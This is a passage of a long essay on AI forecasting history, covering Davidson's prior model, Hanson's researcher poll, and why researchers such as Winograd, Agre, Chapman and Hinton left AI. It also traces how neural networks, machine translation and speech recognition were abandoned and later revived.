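Sixty-four years of failure have moved them from 10 per cent to 12. Starting from 20 per cent, they would reach 23.

The result is very different for an optimist. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of 64 failures is only 1/65, so a 10 per cent belief that AGI is impossible should rise to about 88 per cent. The person with the highest hopes ends up the most pessimistic because the failures surprised them most. They were sure the problem was easy, and almost the only alternative they had allowed for was that it was impossible. They would do better to ask whether it might simply be hard. Davidson took such large changes in belief as a reason to avoid high first-trial probabilities.

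The argument that machines will never think because the promises of the 1960s were broken is strong only for someone who found those promises believable. A sceptic who always expected the work to take centuries has learned almost nothing from the failures.

### Objections to the model

A critic might say that a "first trial" means nothing. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, so it is hard to see what a 1 in 300 chance that year would mean, as opposed to 1 in 1,000, and a year is an arbitrary unit. Davidson accepts that AGI would never have arrived in the first three years, but he replies that the trials are only a convenient way to describe a curve showing how much effort AGI may take, and that people can judge the curve directly. For *k* = 300, the curve gives a 25 per cent chance of success within a century and a 50 per cent chance within 299 years. Someone who counts in months can choose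 a smaller first-trial probability that leaves the curve unchanged.

This deals with the choice of unit. But we then need to know whether 25 per cent in a century was a reasonable guess in 1956, and we can't work that out from the mathematics.

A more serious complaint is that the trials are not alike. Researchers build on earlier work, so the chance of success should start near zero and rise, whereas in Davidson's basic model it is highest in the first year. To test how much this matters, he tried a version in which AGI requires several separate achievements. The chance of success then starts very low, overtakes that in the basic model after 25 to 50 years and slowly falls afterwards. With the same 25 per cent chance of success in the first century, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 5.4 per cent if two achievements are required and 6.9 per cent if a hundred are, compared with 4.2 per cent in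 the basic model. A version in which the steps had to come in a fixed order gave similar results.

These estimates are so close because Davidson assumed only that something was still missing in 2020, which could have been a single step. The chance of general AI by 2036 is much lower if several independent problems have all resisted 64 years of work. Applying Laplace's rule to each problem gives 20 per cent if one remains, 4 per cent if two remain and 0.8 per cent if three do.

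Davidson warned that independence is a very strong assumption here. If researchers had already solved 997 of a thousand problems, the calculation would still treat the last three as extremely hard, because success on the others doesn't affect its estimate for them. Even so, the exercise shows that the main disagreement is about how many major pieces are missing. Goertzel thinks none are, while other researchers think several are. The choice between these views could change the estimate far more than another decade of failure would, and Davidson's model can't be used to make it.

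The weakest part of the model is the choice of 1/300. Davidson based it on four groups of comparable cases:

| Comparison | What it suggested for the first-trial probability |
|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field set out to build | Above 1/3000; about 1/300 on a cautious reading, 1/50 on a hopeful one |
| Major technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or the model would predict too many breakthroughs |
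| Inventions that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 |

He considered the first group the most relevant. He listed eleven successful efforts, which had taken a median of 75 years. This list leaves out the fields that never reached their goal, and he tried to allow for that in his cautious estimate. The conjectures had the best data but the least in common with AGI. Reviewers suggested other comparisons, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold, which would have given a much lower number.

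Davidson concedes nearly all of this. He called the arguments fairly weak, said that others could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more, and hoped that several weak arguments together would at least narrow the range. He does have a good reply about alchemy. Most experts think AGI is possible in principle, human brains show that general intelligence can exist, and a large and growing field is working on it, whereas the philosopher's stone had no such support in 2021.

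Double counting is another risk, and it is difficult to remove. Anyone choosing a first-trial probability in 2021 already knew that AI had missed its early dates. If this knowledge led them to choose a lower number, the formula counts the same failures a second time. Still, the model is more useful than its rough inputs suggest, because to use it, a person who says "they have been failing for seventy years" has to state what they would have expected in 1956.

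### Hanson's poll

The economist Robin Hanson used the kind of evidence that Davidson left out. Starting in 2012, he asked AI researchers he met what share of the distance to human-level ability their subfield had covered in the past twenty years. He thought they would know this better than the future of the whole field.

In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson gave his own answer of 5 to 10 per cent for the work on probability that he knew best. He had noticed no acceleration over the twenty years, and thought progress had arguably slowed over thirty, because Judea Pearl's 1988 book had been such a large advance. According to AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), most of the others also put their subfields at less than 10 per cent. Only one had seen progress speed up, in the slowest subfield.

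A subfield that covers 10 per cent of the distance to human level in twenty years would take 200 years to cover all of it at the same rate, and one that covers 5 per cent would take 400. In his book *The Age of Em*, Hanson concluded that half of the subfields would need about two to four centuries to reach human level at these rates, and that a broadly capable machine would probably take longer, because it would need human-level ability in most subfields.

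Unlike Davidson's model, the poll can be used to distinguish a stuck field from one that is making progress. Davidson recommends extrapolating the rate of progress when there is a good measure of it, such as the number of transistors on a chip. But there is no such measure of the distance to human-level AI, because nobody knows how many ideas are still missing.

The sample was also tiny. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* counts about fifteen experts, whom Hanson asked informally, and compares their answers with those from a larger survey with similar questions. Extrapolating from the answers Hanson collected gives 372 years until human-level AI, while extrapolating from the larger survey gives 36. A method that gives such different results from similar questions is a poor guide to the date.

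AI Impacts also points out that progress in subfields is an imperfect guide to progress in AI as a whole. A machine might count as human-level AI when only a few subfields have reached that standard, or it might depend on a subfield that doesn't exist yet. The early forecasters would have had the second problem, since in 1960 there were no specialists in large language models to ask about progress.

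The most doubtful assumption is that progress continues at the same speed. Hanson's poll included natural language processing, the effort to make programs handle ordinary speech and writing. A subfield that had covered 10 per cent of the distance by 2012 and continued at that pace would have covered about 17 per cent by 2026. That figure seems far too low for language models that people mistake for human beings, even if those models still fall short in other ways. On the other hand, a researcher in robotic grasping told Hanson that the subfield had come less than 1 per cent of the way, and robots still can't match an eight-year-old at everyday physical tasks. Hanson's respondents may have judged the previous twenty years quite well, but in at least one subfield progress was faster over the next fourteen.

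## Who left AI work, and for what reasons?

Unlike the researchers who answered his poll, Hanson had left AI. He did AI research at Lockheed and then at NASA from the mid-1980s until 1993, when he started a doctorate in social science at Caltech, and he later became a professor of economics. By then he had grown interested in how institutions, especially betting markets, could pool what people know.

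Experts who leave AI work have not necessarily concluded that human-level AI is too hard. Hanson left because he had found a subject he wanted to study more. Others left because their methods had stopped working, the money had run out, or they had come to think the work was wrong. More recently, some have left because they thought AI was advancing too fast.

### Winograd after SHRDLU

Terry Winograd left AI after succeeding with SHRDLU, a program he wrote at MIT between 1968 and 1970. Minsky had wanted him to work on children's stories, which Minsky thought much simpler than stories for adults, but Winograd was less sure and preferred something more concrete. SHRDLU held typed conversations in English about coloured blocks, pyramids and boxes on a screen. It simulated a robot that moved the blocks on command, and it could explain why it had made each move. It had complete information about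 this small simulated world, which no program has about the real world.

Winograd moved to Stanford in 1973. A few years later he looked up Fernando Flores, a former member of Salvador Allende's government in Chile who had spent three years in prison after the coup. Two Stanford professors had found Flores a job in the computer science department because Chile would release him only if he had work abroad. Flores gave Winograd a book on the philosophy of science, and their conversations led to a paper, a monograph and, in 1986, the book *Understanding Computers and Cognition*. In it they attacked the assumption that human intelligence manipulates symbols much as an AI program does. Winograd also credited his talks with Dreyfus for the change in his research.

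In 2000 Winograd described leaving AI to Vendelø (2002), in *An Interview with Terry A. Winograd*. For about five years he had no label for his work, because he was writing philosophy without being a philosopher. Graduate students in a computer science department could not build careers on that. He settled on human-computer interaction, the study of how people and computers can work well together, and decided that he had been doing it all along. One of his aims with SHRDLU had been to make computers easier to use, and he had since realised that this was not the same as making them use ordinary language. In a remark in *SHRDLU, understanding, anthropomorphisation and hindsight bias*, he explained that ordinary conversation works only if the listener is really intelligent, and since a computer isn't, other ways of communicating with it can work better.

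The Almanac quotes Winograd more recently as saying that he dropped the assumption that he was modelling human thought and turned to people "as beings with needs". In his own short biography, Winograd says he went on to create Stanford's research group on human-computer interaction and helped found the university's design school.

Winograd left partly because he had lost faith in the method and partly because he needed a subject that students could work on. He had helped to found Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility out of fear of nuclear war, but he told Vendelø that this political work had nothing to do with his leaving AI.

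He also didn't leave out of a belief that machines could never think. In 2000 he said that thinking was a purely mechanical process and that AI would happen, but much later than many of its proponents expected. He said that a scientist two hundred years ago might have found the brain fascinating but would have got nowhere, because the background knowledge did not exist. He thought AI was in the same position. He expected the missing science to come from biology, perhaps after another 10, 20 or 50 years of great research, rather than from further work on computers.

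His doubts about the symbolic programs of the 1970s have held up better than this forecast. Progress in language models has come far more from computing power and data than from any discovery about the brain. He partly anticipated this, expecting statistics and processing power to perform acceptably on many tasks that people had thought required real understanding, as they already did in speech dictation. But he thought none of the resulting programs would seem to think like a person, and in the recent Turing tests some did, at least for a few minutes.

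### Agre and Chapman

Philip Agre and David Chapman were graduate students at MIT's AI laboratory in the 1980s, and they tried to change the field before they left it. Agre (1997) described his experience in *Toward a Critical Technical Practice*. He had arrived knowing little besides mathematics and computers, and for years he failed to find an original topic. Every topic he explored led back to a few technical solutions that others had already tried. In research on how programs learn concepts, for example, every line of thought ended in the same piece of mathematics. He eventually decided that the field's habits of thought excluded other ideas.

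At that time, most AI researchers assumed that an intelligent agent builds a full description of its situation, uses logic to work out a series of actions that will reach its goal, and then carries them out. Agre began to write down in great detail what he did when he washed the dishes or took out the rubbish, and he and Chapman found little planning in it. In *An interview with David Chapman about the offloaded brain*, Chapman described his favourite example to Marick, a stack of mismatched bowls in a student household. People take a decent bowl from near the top, wash it and put it back on top, so the good bowls collect there without anyone planning it or keeping track of the order.

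To show that a program could work this way too, they wrote Pengi, which played a video game about a penguin and some hostile bees. A bee that gets next to the penguin kills it, and either side can crush the other by kicking a block of ice. Pengi's simulated vision marked only the few things that mattered at that moment, such as the bee that was a threat. When the penguin, a block and that bee were in line, Pengi ran to the block and kicked it if the penguin was nearer, and got out of the way if the bee was. The part that chose the actions had no memory and decided afresh at each tick of the game's clock, so Pengi had no plan to repair when a bee wandered off in the middle of an attack.

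Chapman told Marick that the game had been far too hard for other AI programs of the day. Pengi could follow more moving objects than a person can, but it still played much worse than a competent human because Agre and Chapman had given it only a few tactics. They meant to add more but never did, because Agre had a thesis to finish and Chapman wanted to take the research in a different direction.

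Agre came to think that Pengi still contained some of the old confusions, partly because it had a view of its whole world from above, which no creature with a body has. He also could not argue his colleagues out of their assumptions. They told him that if his ideas were better, he should write programs that outperformed everyone else's. He thought this demand shut out criticism, because they could redescribe any program he wrote in the terms he was trying to replace. He received his doctorate in 1988 and spent several years trying to reform the field. Feeling that he had said all he could by writing programs, he then became a social scientist who studied computing and networks.

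Agre was convinced that AI was misguided and stuck, but he warned against treating an impasse as proof that the whole enterprise had failed. Research in a style close to his own had become accepted within AI, although he suspected that military interest in autonomous robots had helped. In *Making AI Philosophical Again*, Masís (2014) sees Agre's lasting contribution less as a workable alternative than as pressing technical researchers to examine their own ideas. Agre's departure is therefore better evidence of how hard it was to change AI from the inside in the 1980s than of how hard it is to build an intelligent machine.

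Chapman's reasons are more practical. According to Nautilus' *The Limits of Formal Learning, or Why Robots Can’t Dance* (2016), after proving a mathematical result about planning, he concluded that human-level AI might be possible in principle but that no available approach had much chance of achieving it. In 1990 he proposed teaching a robot to dance. Dancing has no goal, and people mostly learn it from better dancers, so it seemed a good way to study skills that develop through practice and imitation. Soon afterwards he and Agre realised that they could not yet turn these ideas into working programs. One part of the proposal, using machine learning to control a light and flexible robot, needed more computing power than they had. In 2016 Chapman told Nautilus that other researchers had recently succeeded with that part.

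These were Chapman's reasons for ending projects, and he may have had others for leaving the field. He writes in *About my sites* that he founded, ran and sold a biotechnology software company. He now writes about philosophy and Buddhism, and he has written a book against AI, which he considers harmful and risky. That view dates from much later, and nothing he told either interviewer suggests that it influenced him around 1990.

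### Reasons that had little to do with difficulty

Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot that took part in the recent Turing tests. In its best-known role, it imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions. He was dismayed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped such programs could treat patients. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he argued that computers ought not to do certain jobs, such as those of a judge or a therapist, whether or not they could. He stayed at MIT but became one of the field's best-known critics. He also doubted that a machine without a human body and upbringing could fully understand people, but his moral objection didn't depend on this doubt and would be more urgent if human-level AI were easy to build.

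Yudkowsky's turn away from building AI quickly was also about danger.

Hugo de Garis tried to build artificial brains by letting neural networks evolve in special hardware, first in Kyoto and then at Starlab, a private laboratory in Brussels. He lost that job when Starlab went bankrupt in 2001, but continued at universities in the United States and China. He retired from Xiamen University in 2010 and took up mathematics and physics, though he had not lost faith in the project. In *The Artilect War* he predicted that people would fight a terrible war this century over whether to build machines vastly more intelligent than themselves.

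Lack of money is not a clear-cut reason for leaving, because funding ends for different reasons. Investors and governments sometimes stop paying because research has disappointed them, and counting the lost jobs as further evidence then counts the same disappointment twice. At other times the cause is unrelated to the research. A scandal about an investor was one reason Goertzel's staff at Webmind lost their jobs.

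### The same complaints from people who stayed

Drew McDermott, who warned of an AI winter in 1984, gave up a method but stayed in the field. He had been among those trying to write everyday knowledge in formal logic so that programs could deduce what to expect. In 1986 he and Steve Hanks showed that the most popular versions of this approach failed on a simple story. Someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man. A program should conclude that the man dies.

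Nobody can list everything that stays the same as time passes, so researchers had added a rule that facts persist unless something changes them, and told the program to prefer the story with the fewest exceptions. Suppose someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a man. In the natural version, the gun stays loaded and the man dies. In another version, the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and the man survives. Each version contains one exception, so nothing in the logic favored the first.

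The next year, in *A Critique of Pure Reason*, McDermott concluded that the project rested on a false assumption, because too little of ordinary thinking is deduction. Other researchers later found ways to handle the story about the gun, but he did not return to the larger project. He stayed at Yale, kept working on planning, and helped create a standard language for describing planning problems to programs.

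Twenty-five years later, some people who had left AI and some who had stayed still agreed about the state of the field. Arora (2011), in *From Technologist to Philosopher*, quotes Damon Horowitz, who had left AI for philosophy. His systems did well at specific tasks but failed when anything around them changed, and he decided he had built only "a bunch of clever toys". MIT Technology Review's *Unthinking Machines* (2011) reported that several founders and leading figures of AI and cognitive science gave a harsh assessment of the field's progress over the previous few decades. Minsky asked why there were no robots to send into the damaged Japanese nuclear reactors. He and other speakers wanted a return to curiosity-driven research, while Horowitz urged people to quit their technology jobs and study the humanities.

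Like Horowitz, Minsky was unimpressed with recent progress, but he thought the remedy was better research. People's decisions to leave depend on their temperament, age and other options as well as their view of the field, so we learn more about the problem from their accounts of what went wrong than from their departures.

### What the reasons say about difficulty

| Person | What they gave up | Main reason | Evidence that AI is hard? |
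|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd | AI, by 1986 | The method was wrong and basic science was missing | Yes |
| Agre | AI, some years after 1988 | The field's way of thinking was mistaken | Some |
| Chapman | AI, after 1990 | Probably that his next ideas were not yet feasible | Yes, with the computers of the time |
| McDermott | Logic as the basis of AI, 1987 | Too little of thinking is deduction | Yes, if one relies on logic |
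| Horowitz | AI, by 2011 | His programs could not cope with change | Yes |
| Hanson | AI, 1993 | Another field looked better | Hardly any |
| De Garis | AI, 2010 | Retirement | No |
| Weizenbaum | Building AI, by 1976 | Some uses of computers are wrong | No |

The first four reached the same verdict, but not independently. All had been students at MIT's AI laboratory. Winograd, Agre and Chapman drew on Dreyfus, and Agre and Chapman developed their ideas together. All four worked within the same tradition, in which programmers wrote knowledge and rules by hand. Their testimony is strong evidence that this tradition was in trouble by the 1980s. It is much less relevant to programs that learn from data, which none of the four had spent years trying to build.

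Horowitz's complaint is somewhat broader, since many kinds of programs fail when circumstances change. But he was describing systems he had built, and other people's systems might have worked better under those conditions.

### Leaving because AI seemed too fast

In the best-known recent departures, by contrast, researchers left warning of AI's dangers. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in May 2023 at the age of 75. He wanted to speak about those dangers without considering the effect on the company, and he also said he was getting too old for detailed technical work. He had once thought that machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer believed this. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested.

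If Winograd's exit is evidence that AI was hard, Hinton's is evidence that it had become easier, since both men knew the subject from the inside and acted on what they had seen. But the same cautions apply to Hinton. His age was part of his reason for leaving, and what he had seen language models do by 2023 is better evidence than his resignation. Coxon presumably gave up a good deal of money by leaving before his equity vested, which makes it more likely that he meant what he said but doesn't show that he was right.

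Researchers who left the field early over safety may not have expected human-level AI soon. Someone who gave it only a 10 per cent chance of arriving within ten years might still refuse to work on it if they thought it would probably be fatal.

### Stories without a denominator

Hinton is also the most famous example of someone who stayed. Wright (2026), who interviewed him in 1983 and again decades later, remembers him from the first interview as an "ebullient advocate for a maverick AI research program", unlike the sombre man who now warns of extinction. Wright suspects that in 1983 even Hinton did not fully see what his approach could lead to. Yann LeCun also took up neural networks when the field was practically dead (Language Log, *Chomsky and the origins of AI research*, 2026). Both men now look farsighted because neural networks revived. People who persisted with ideas that never worked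 are interviewed less often, so the famous cases make persistence look wiser than it usually is.

The people we hear about leaving AI are just as unrepresentative. In *Insiders' Critiques of AI Methods*, Ward listed five items by four people, including two by himself, and described them as mostly explanations by former AI researchers of why they had left. At least two of the four, McDermott and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, never left the field. Ward also invited readers to send him more critical reflections on AI, which gave researchers who were content in their work little reason to reply.

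None of these people counted how many of their colleagues stayed, or compared AI with other fields that people also leave in large numbers. Without such figures, their stories can't show whether AI loses unusually many researchers. Suppose that over ten years, 300 of 1,000 researchers leave a field whose problem is extremely hard, and 200 of 1,000 leave one whose problem is only fairly hard. If eight people from each field publish their reasons for leaving, readers couldn't tell from the essays which field had lost more researchers.

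Without figures on who left and why, AI can look harder than it is. Researchers who leave after a philosophical crisis are more likely to write about it than those who leave for a better salary, so published reasons for leaving overrepresent judgments about the field. Readers also tend to look for such essays when AI is doing badly and they want an explanation.

Many people must have left AI because they were making no progress, but people who abandon a thesis seldom write a memoir. Former colleagues may also stop listening to those who leave. In *The art of public design* (2000), Agre recalls that some of his friends from computer science fell away after he stopped building things, and that one of them told him he was wasting his life.

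Departures can also change what the field appears to believe. Suppose half of a hundred researchers expect human-level AI within thirty years. If twenty of the doubters leave and nobody changes their mind, 50 of the remaining 80 will expect it, and a survey will show the share rising from 50 per cent to about 63. If those who think AI is close and dangerous leave instead, the field will look more sceptical.

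## Which abandoned lines of AI research later succeeded, and which did not?

In the 1960s, most of the people working on neural networks, machine translation and speech recognition gave them up, or their funders did, but all three now work well. The big projects of the next two decades, which relied on logic and hand-written rules, have not come back in the form their founders intended. Abandonment on this scale happened only occasionally. When Winograd and Agre left AI, for example, their colleagues carried on.

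### The perceptron

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with an adjustable strength, or weight. People train it by giving it examples and changing the weights when its answers are wrong. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented an early version, the perceptron, at a press conference in Washington in July 1958. He had not yet built the machine, so he simulated it on an IBM computer. The simulation correctly identified whether a square was on the left or the right in 97 of 100 trials.

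The New York Times wrote that the Navy, which was paying for the project, expected the perceptron to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. According to the newspaper, Rosenblatt said that only one more step, though a difficult one, would allow it to translate speech instantly. He gave no date, so nobody can score the forecast. He later complained that reporters had shown the discretion of "a pack of happy bloodhounds". *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) points out how little the demonstration involved. The perceptron compared patterns by how much they overlapped on its grid of sensors, so it could not have told a square from a triangle of about the same size.

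Minsky, who had been at school with Rosenblatt, argued with him at conferences for years. Minsky recalled that by about 1965, perceptron researchers wanted money for bigger machines but didn't seem to be getting anywhere. He and Papert decided to work out mathematically what such machines could do, and published the results in *Perceptrons* in 1969. Papert later admitted there was "some hostility" behind the research.

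### What Minsky and Papert proved

The simplest perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers "yes" if the total is above a threshold. Suppose it has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and should answer "yes" when exactly one of them is 1. Logicians call this function exclusive-or, or XOR. With weights *a* and *b* and threshold *t*, the perceptron has to meet four conditions:

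- With both inputs at 0 the total is 0 and the answer is "no", so *t* is at least 0.
- With only the first input at 1, the answer is "yes", so *a* is greater than *t*.
- With only the second input at 1, the answer is "yes", so *b* is greater than *t*.
- With both inputs at 1, the answer is "no", so *a* + *b* is at most *t*.

The second and third conditions imply that *a* + *b* is greater than 2*t*. Since 2*t* is at least *t*, this contradicts the fourth condition, so no choice of weights will work, however long the training lasts.

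Researchers knew well before 1969 that one extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. In one solution, both inputs have a weight of 1 and the output has a threshold of 0.5. The extra unit switches on only when both inputs are 1, and then subtracts 2 from the total. One active input gives a total of 1, which is a "yes", and two give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, which is a "no".

Minsky and Papert proved a more general limit on perceptrons. Rosenblatt's perceptrons already had a middle layer of units, each connected to some of the points on a grid, but those connections were fixed and only the weights leading to the output could change. Minsky and Papert showed that to tell whether the number of black points is odd or even, at least one middle unit must be connected to every point on the grid. To tell whether a black shape is all in one piece, at least one unit needs a number of connections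 that grows without limit as the grid gets bigger. The perceptron Rosenblatt eventually built had a grid of 400 points and at most 40 connections per middle unit, so it could never have learned the odd-or-even task for the whole grid.

Minsky and Papert's proofs still hold. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block objected that people can't do such tasks at a glance either, and that perceptron researchers regarded the simple machine as a temporary step. They were more interested in networks with several layers of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert had proved nothing about those networks. They offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and said it was important to find out whether they were right.

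### Why the support fell

A standard AI textbook that Muehlhauser cites says the book soon reduced funding to almost nothing. Olazaran's interviews show that much of the damage came before the book. A group at Stanford Research Institute gave up neural networks in 1966, when its money ran out, and started the project that produced the robot Shakey. Bernard Widrow, who led another of the main groups, had turned to antennas and telephone systems, where his learning method worked well. Marvin Denicoff, who helped to fund AI at the Office of Naval Research, said he knew "for a fact" that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book came out.

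Rosenblatt needed far more than the Navy office's usual grants of $40,000 or $50,000. Only the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), also part of the defence department, could pay for large machines, and it preferred AI based on logic and symbols. American science budgets also began to grow more slowly around 1965, and funders began to ask for practical results. Rosenblatt kept working on perceptrons until he died in a boating accident in 1971.

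The dates don't entirely clear Minsky and Papert of blame, because many of their arguments were circulating by the mid-1960s. Olazaran goes further, arguing that the evidence didn't compel anyone to take their side and that it won because it had stronger allies. He is convincing about Minsky and Papert's guess on larger networks, which was unproven, but he understates a technical obstacle. Nobody knew a good way to train a network with several adjustable layers, and Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt and admired him, thought a large machine would have been pointless at the time.

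### The returns of 1986 and 2012

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that back-propagation could train networks with several layers. When units have an all-or-nothing threshold, a small change to a weight in an early layer usually makes no difference to the answer, so it doesn't show which way to adjust the weight. Back-propagation requires units whose output rises smoothly, so that a small change in any weight makes a small change in the answer. Calculus can then be used to find how much each weight contributes to the error, starting at the output and going back one layer at a time. Paul Werbos had described the idea in his 1974 thesis, but few people noticed.

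Back-propagation did not immediately make neural networks the leading method, and many researchers lost interest in them again in the 1990s. The decisive result came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a contest to label photographs. Their network's five guesses left out the right label for 15.3 per cent of the pictures, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next best entry.

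The 1986 advance was a training method, whereas the main changes by 2012 were in data and computing power. The winners trained their network on 1.2 million labelled photographs, using two graphics cards made for video games. The network still used Rosenblatt's basic idea, but it had about 60 million adjustable numbers. His machine, with 512 middle units and 8 outputs, could have had at most about 4,000.

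Claude Shannon's 1963 forecast about artificial nerve networks was nearly right. He called the research important, with "a long-range future", but expected nothing spectacular for ten or twenty years without a breakthrough in understanding the brain.

### Machine translation

In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated a few carefully chosen Russian sentences into English. Ten years later, three American government agencies set up a committee called ALPAC because they were worried about the lack of progress. Its chairman was John Pierce of Bell Labs, who had asked Minsky and McCarthy in 1961 how long everyone would have to wait.

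The committee's report appeared in November 1966, and Hutchins (1996) summarizes it in detail in *ALPAC*. Most of the report was about whether the government needed machine translation at all. The agencies mainly wanted Russian documents translated into English, and they had plenty of translators for that. One translation service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 a month. An Air Force unit took 109 days to produce a document with its machine, mostly because people had to correct the output, compared with at least 65 days when it hired outside translators.

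The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It noted that the 1954 samples were more readable than the latest ones. Hutchins considers that comparison unfair, because the early program had been built for those sentences, while the later ones had to deal with any text. He also questions the committee's figure of $20 million spent, which included computing equipment, conferences and the cost of the committee itself. He puts the true figure nearer $12 million or $13 million.

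As with neural networks, part of the decline came before the famous publication. Three university projects had ended by 1964, and Georgetown had received no money since 1963. Two others continued into the 1970s. Hirst (2013) notes that the committee wanted the money to go instead to computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. American government support for machine translation disappeared for about twenty years, and Hutchins recalls that being interested in the subject became almost shameful.

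He agrees that ALPAC was right to be sceptical about the quality of machine translation. Its forecast of "no immediate or predictable prospect" was accurate for a long time, though people often tell the story as one of short-sighted officials.

The first revival, in the 1980s, still relied largely on rules. Hutchins writes in *Machine Translation* that researchers built new kinds of systems that analysed a sentence before translating it, and that some went into regular use. Around 1990 a group at IBM instead used programs to estimate which English and French words and phrases tended to correspond, based on millions of paired sentences from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament. Google, which had used statistical methods for years, began switching to neural networks in 2016 and reported about 60 per cent fewer errors on several pairs of languages.

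By then data, computing power and methods had all changed. Researchers returned to the goal of the 1950s work, but not to its dictionaries and grammar rules.

### Speech recognition

In 1952 Bell Labs built a machine that recognised spoken digits, according to EBSCO's *Speech Recognition Machines Master One Thousand Words*. In 1969 Pierce, by then a senior research executive there, attacked speech recognition research in a letter to an acoustics journal. Liberman (2010) quotes the letter at length in *Fred Jelinek*. Pierce compared the field's attraction to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and wrote, "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour." He said researchers built elaborate systems that did little or failed for obscure reasons, and he called this work "an experience, not an experiment" because nobody learned anything definite from it.

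Pierce also argued that a machine could not type out ordinary speech without a native speaker's intelligence and command of English. Furui (古井, 2015), in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, summarises the argument with Pierce's example of a noisy train, where a native speaker can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner can't. Listeners catch only part of what people say and guess the rest from what they know. In the letter's abstract, which IEEE (2021) reproduces, Pierce wrote more mildly that general-purpose speech recognition "seems far away".

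Bell Labs stopped its speech research for several years, until a visiting Japanese scientist, Itakura, restarted it. Liberman believes that the letter did even more harm than ALPAC and halted most speech research in the United States. That seems somewhat overstated, since ARPA began a large speech project in 1971, two years after the letter.

IBM also started work, for an odd reason. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, recalls that the company feared computers would soon be so powerful that nobody would need better ones, and somebody suggested that speech recognition would use up a lot of computing. Frederick Jelinek, who took over the group in 1972, had spent ten years on information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable channels. He treated speech as a message that had passed through such a channel. Given a sound *A*, his programs looked for the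 words *W* that made this product as large as possible:

P(*A* | *W*) × P(*W*)

The first factor is the probability that someone saying those words would produce that sound. The second is the probability that anyone would say those words. "Two tickets, please" and "too tickets, please" sound identical, so the first factor is the same for both, but the second is much larger for "two tickets, please".

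IBM estimated the second factor by counting how often each sequence of three words occurred in a large collection of text. Many valid sequences never occurred there and would have had a probability of zero, so the group blended in the counts for pairs and single words. A linguist in the group had promised to write "a little grammar" for the job but never did. By 1984 the group had a system that took dictation almost as fast as people spoke, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Users had to train it to their own voice and pause after every word.

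Counting word sequences is a crude substitute for the knowledge that Pierce said listeners rely on. He was right that a machine needs some way to predict what people will say, but machines became useful with far less than a native speaker's understanding.

Many experts didn't expect this to work. Bob Moore recalls in Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek* that when he heard Jelinek in 1984, he was sure the approach "could not possibly be useful", but he changed his mind over the following years. In 1986 ARPA, now called DARPA, started a new speech programme in which every group trained and tested its system on the same recordings and received a score. Some researchers said the constant testing felt like being back in kindergarten, but the tests dealt with Pierce's complaint because anyone could see which methods worked. Liberman judged in 2010 that many small improvements had made both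 speech recognition and translation quite workable, "without any major breakthroughs". Neural networks have since improved both a great deal.

Speech recognition also needed a new method, more data and faster computers. The method came first, but it depended on recorded speech and text that nobody had in 1969 and on computers fast enough to search through the possible sentences.

### The Lighthill report

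The British government asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, to review AI, and published his report in 1973. He had few objections to programs for specific industrial tasks or to computer models of the brain. He criticized the work meant to connect the two, above all the attempt to build general-purpose robots. He thought this work had failed to deliver what its supporters promised, mainly because of the combinatorial explosion that had defeated the early chess programs. Muehlhauser cites a textbook account that Britain then ended support for AI at all but two universities.

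Some historians date the first AI winter from this report and from cuts at ARPA at about the same time, but Muehlhauser found that historians disagree. Nils Nilsson, who had worked on Shakey, called the decade from 1975 "boomtimes", because the promise of useful applications kept overall funding up. The winter was severe in Britain, but it's less clear that there was one everywhere.

The programme Lighthill criticised never returned as a whole, but some parts of it did very well. Game programmers still use a method for finding the shortest route that Nilsson and his colleagues developed for Shakey. But robots that act by reasoning from a logical description of the world have not become the general-purpose machines originally planned, and robotics researchers today rely much more on learning.

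### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

Expert systems brought money back into AI. By 1988 the Digital Equipment Corporation had 40 in use, and DuPont had 100, with 500 more in development. But the AI researchers Minsky and Roger Schank had criticized the programs in 1984, pointing out that they mostly used twenty-year-old methods that cheaper computers had made practical.

The boom collapsed from about 1987. Ordinary computers caught up with the expensive specialized machines that many AI programs ran on, and the makers of those machines lost their market. Companies also found that large collections of rules were hard to keep up to date, because the programs couldn't learn and every correction required an expert and a programmer. The programs also failed on cases their developers had not foreseen. This was the second AI winter, which McDermott had warned of in 1984. Many offices still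 use rule-based software for tasks such as checking tax forms, but hardly anyone now regards it as a route to human-level AI.

In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers designed to run many steps of logical deduction at once. The computers were eventually supposed to converse and translate. The United States and Britain responded with their own programmes. The Japanese project ended in 1992 after spending more than 400 million dollars. Its engineers had built working parallel computers and trained many researchers, but there was little demand for the machines, and the government offered the software to anyone for free. Large parallel computers did later become central to AI, but they ran neural networks instead of logical deduction.

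### Cyc

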